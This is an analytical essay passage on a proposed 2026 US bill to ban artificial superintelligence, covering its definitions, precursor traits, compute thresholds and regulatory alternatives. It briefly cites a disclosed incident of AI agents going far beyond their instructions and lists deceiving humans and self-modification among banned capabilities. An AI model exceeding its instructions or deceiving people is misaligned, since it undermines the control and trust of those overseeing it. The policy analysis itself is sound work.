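In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders's announcement cited a disclosed incident in which AI agents went far beyond their instructions. The bill has not passed, and Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. It is still a useful test because its sponsors had to express Aguirre's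 diagram in legal language.

The bill described in Stan (2026), *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers any system that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work. The second covers any system that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. Both kinds would be permanently illegal. Work on "advanced" systems, those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, any company building or selling such systems would need a charter from the department.

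The first definition does not require autonomy, so a machine that outperformed people in most fields but only answered questions would be as illegal as an agent with the same abilities. The second definition is less likely to cover tools, because a system that stops after giving its answer can plan but cannot carry out its plans. Even then, a court might ask how much work it would take to add a loop that lets the system act. In the summary they published before introducing the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar extended the first definition to systems that someone could "easily" modify to exhibit the banned capabilities.

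The bill would also ban systems that are not yet superintelligent. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill, quotes its definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed any of them. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the capacity to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

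Read literally, these provisions would treat some familiar arrangements as follows:

| System | Superintelligence? | Precursor trait? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool that only reads heart scans | No | Probably none |
| Tool that designs proteins | No | Yes, if it could help design a biological weapon |
| Scientist AI at full strength | Yes, if it beats people in most fields | Yes, if it could greatly accelerate AI research |
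| Model that AI researchers work with closely | No, if only the team is superhuman | Yes, if it greatly accelerates their research |

A strong tool would therefore often be illegal. If Drexler was right that AI research could speed itself up without agents, the sponsors have good reason to include tools in the first trait. But the trait would also cover Scientist AI, which Bengio proposed partly as an aid to research on safer AI. A system good enough for that work would almost certainly be useful for other AI research too.

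The definitions apply to AI systems, so a closely coupled team that reached superintelligent capability with the help of a weaker model would not itself be an illegal superintelligence. But the first trait describes a good research partner almost perfectly, because a model can only "accelerate" research that somebody is already doing. The co-improvement that Weston and Foerster recommend for safety would be one of the clearest cases. Such cases would also be common. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems had become "increasingly integral" to research at leading AI companies by January 2026.

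The trait also belongs to the model, regardless of how people use it. A hospital that used a general model only to discuss diagnoses would possess an illegal system if the same model could greatly speed up AI research elsewhere. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs. The bill would allow the heart-scan tool, but it might prohibit the general models that currently diagnose best.

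It is unclear how much acceleration counts as "greatly". Reason cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research. A court could decide either way on whether a doubling is enough. But the bill also covers any system that can "automate" research, without the qualifier "greatly", and the sponsors said in their press release that today's models can do that. By that description, the ban would apply to existing models as soon as it became law. Reason treats this as a drafting failure, though people who want development to stop at roughly the present level might see it as the bill's purpose.

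Developers would have trouble knowing in advance whether they were breaking the law. They often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training, when they already possess it. Violations can carry up to 20 years in prison, and the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate conduct. The bill would require companies to submit plans to the department before development, which would help if officials could predict a model's abilities better than its developers can. A cautious company would probably avoid strong general tools and keep to narrow ones, which is close to what Aguirre wants.

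An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, counts long-term autonomous operation among the characteristics of superintelligence, according to Congress Docket, so a system that remained a tool would fall outside its definition. The bill aimed to set up government testing and gather evidence for later rules. ETO AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) gives the bill's threshold for an advanced system as more than 10²⁶ operations, which is ten times the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill and a tenth of Aguirre's cap. Even among people who want a numerical threshold, there is little agreement about where the danger begins.

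A law that bans only autonomous systems protects useful tools but is easier to evade. A company could train a model far above human ability, sell it as a tool, and leave customers to write the loop that makes it an agent. A law that ignores autonomy closes that gap by banning the tool as well. A third option is to regulate deployment, so that a company could own a powerful model but would need permission to let it run unattended, spend money or contact strangers. That matches the difference between a tool and an agent, but inspectors would have to watch thousands of customers rather than the few data centres they would watch under a limit on training.

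National law also applies only within a country's borders. The Sanders and Casar bill would make an international ban the aim of American policy and use export controls to support it. In the UK, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, but bills of this type very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

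In November 2026 Casar suggested starting with a "skinny bill" against only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. The larger bill uses the term once and doesn't define it. A narrow law could ban a process and keep the tools legal, for example by forbidding any system to train its successor unless people choose the design and approve each run. Research partnerships could then continue. Legislators would still have to decide how much those people must understand, since a company could otherwise comply by paying someone to approve runs without understanding them.
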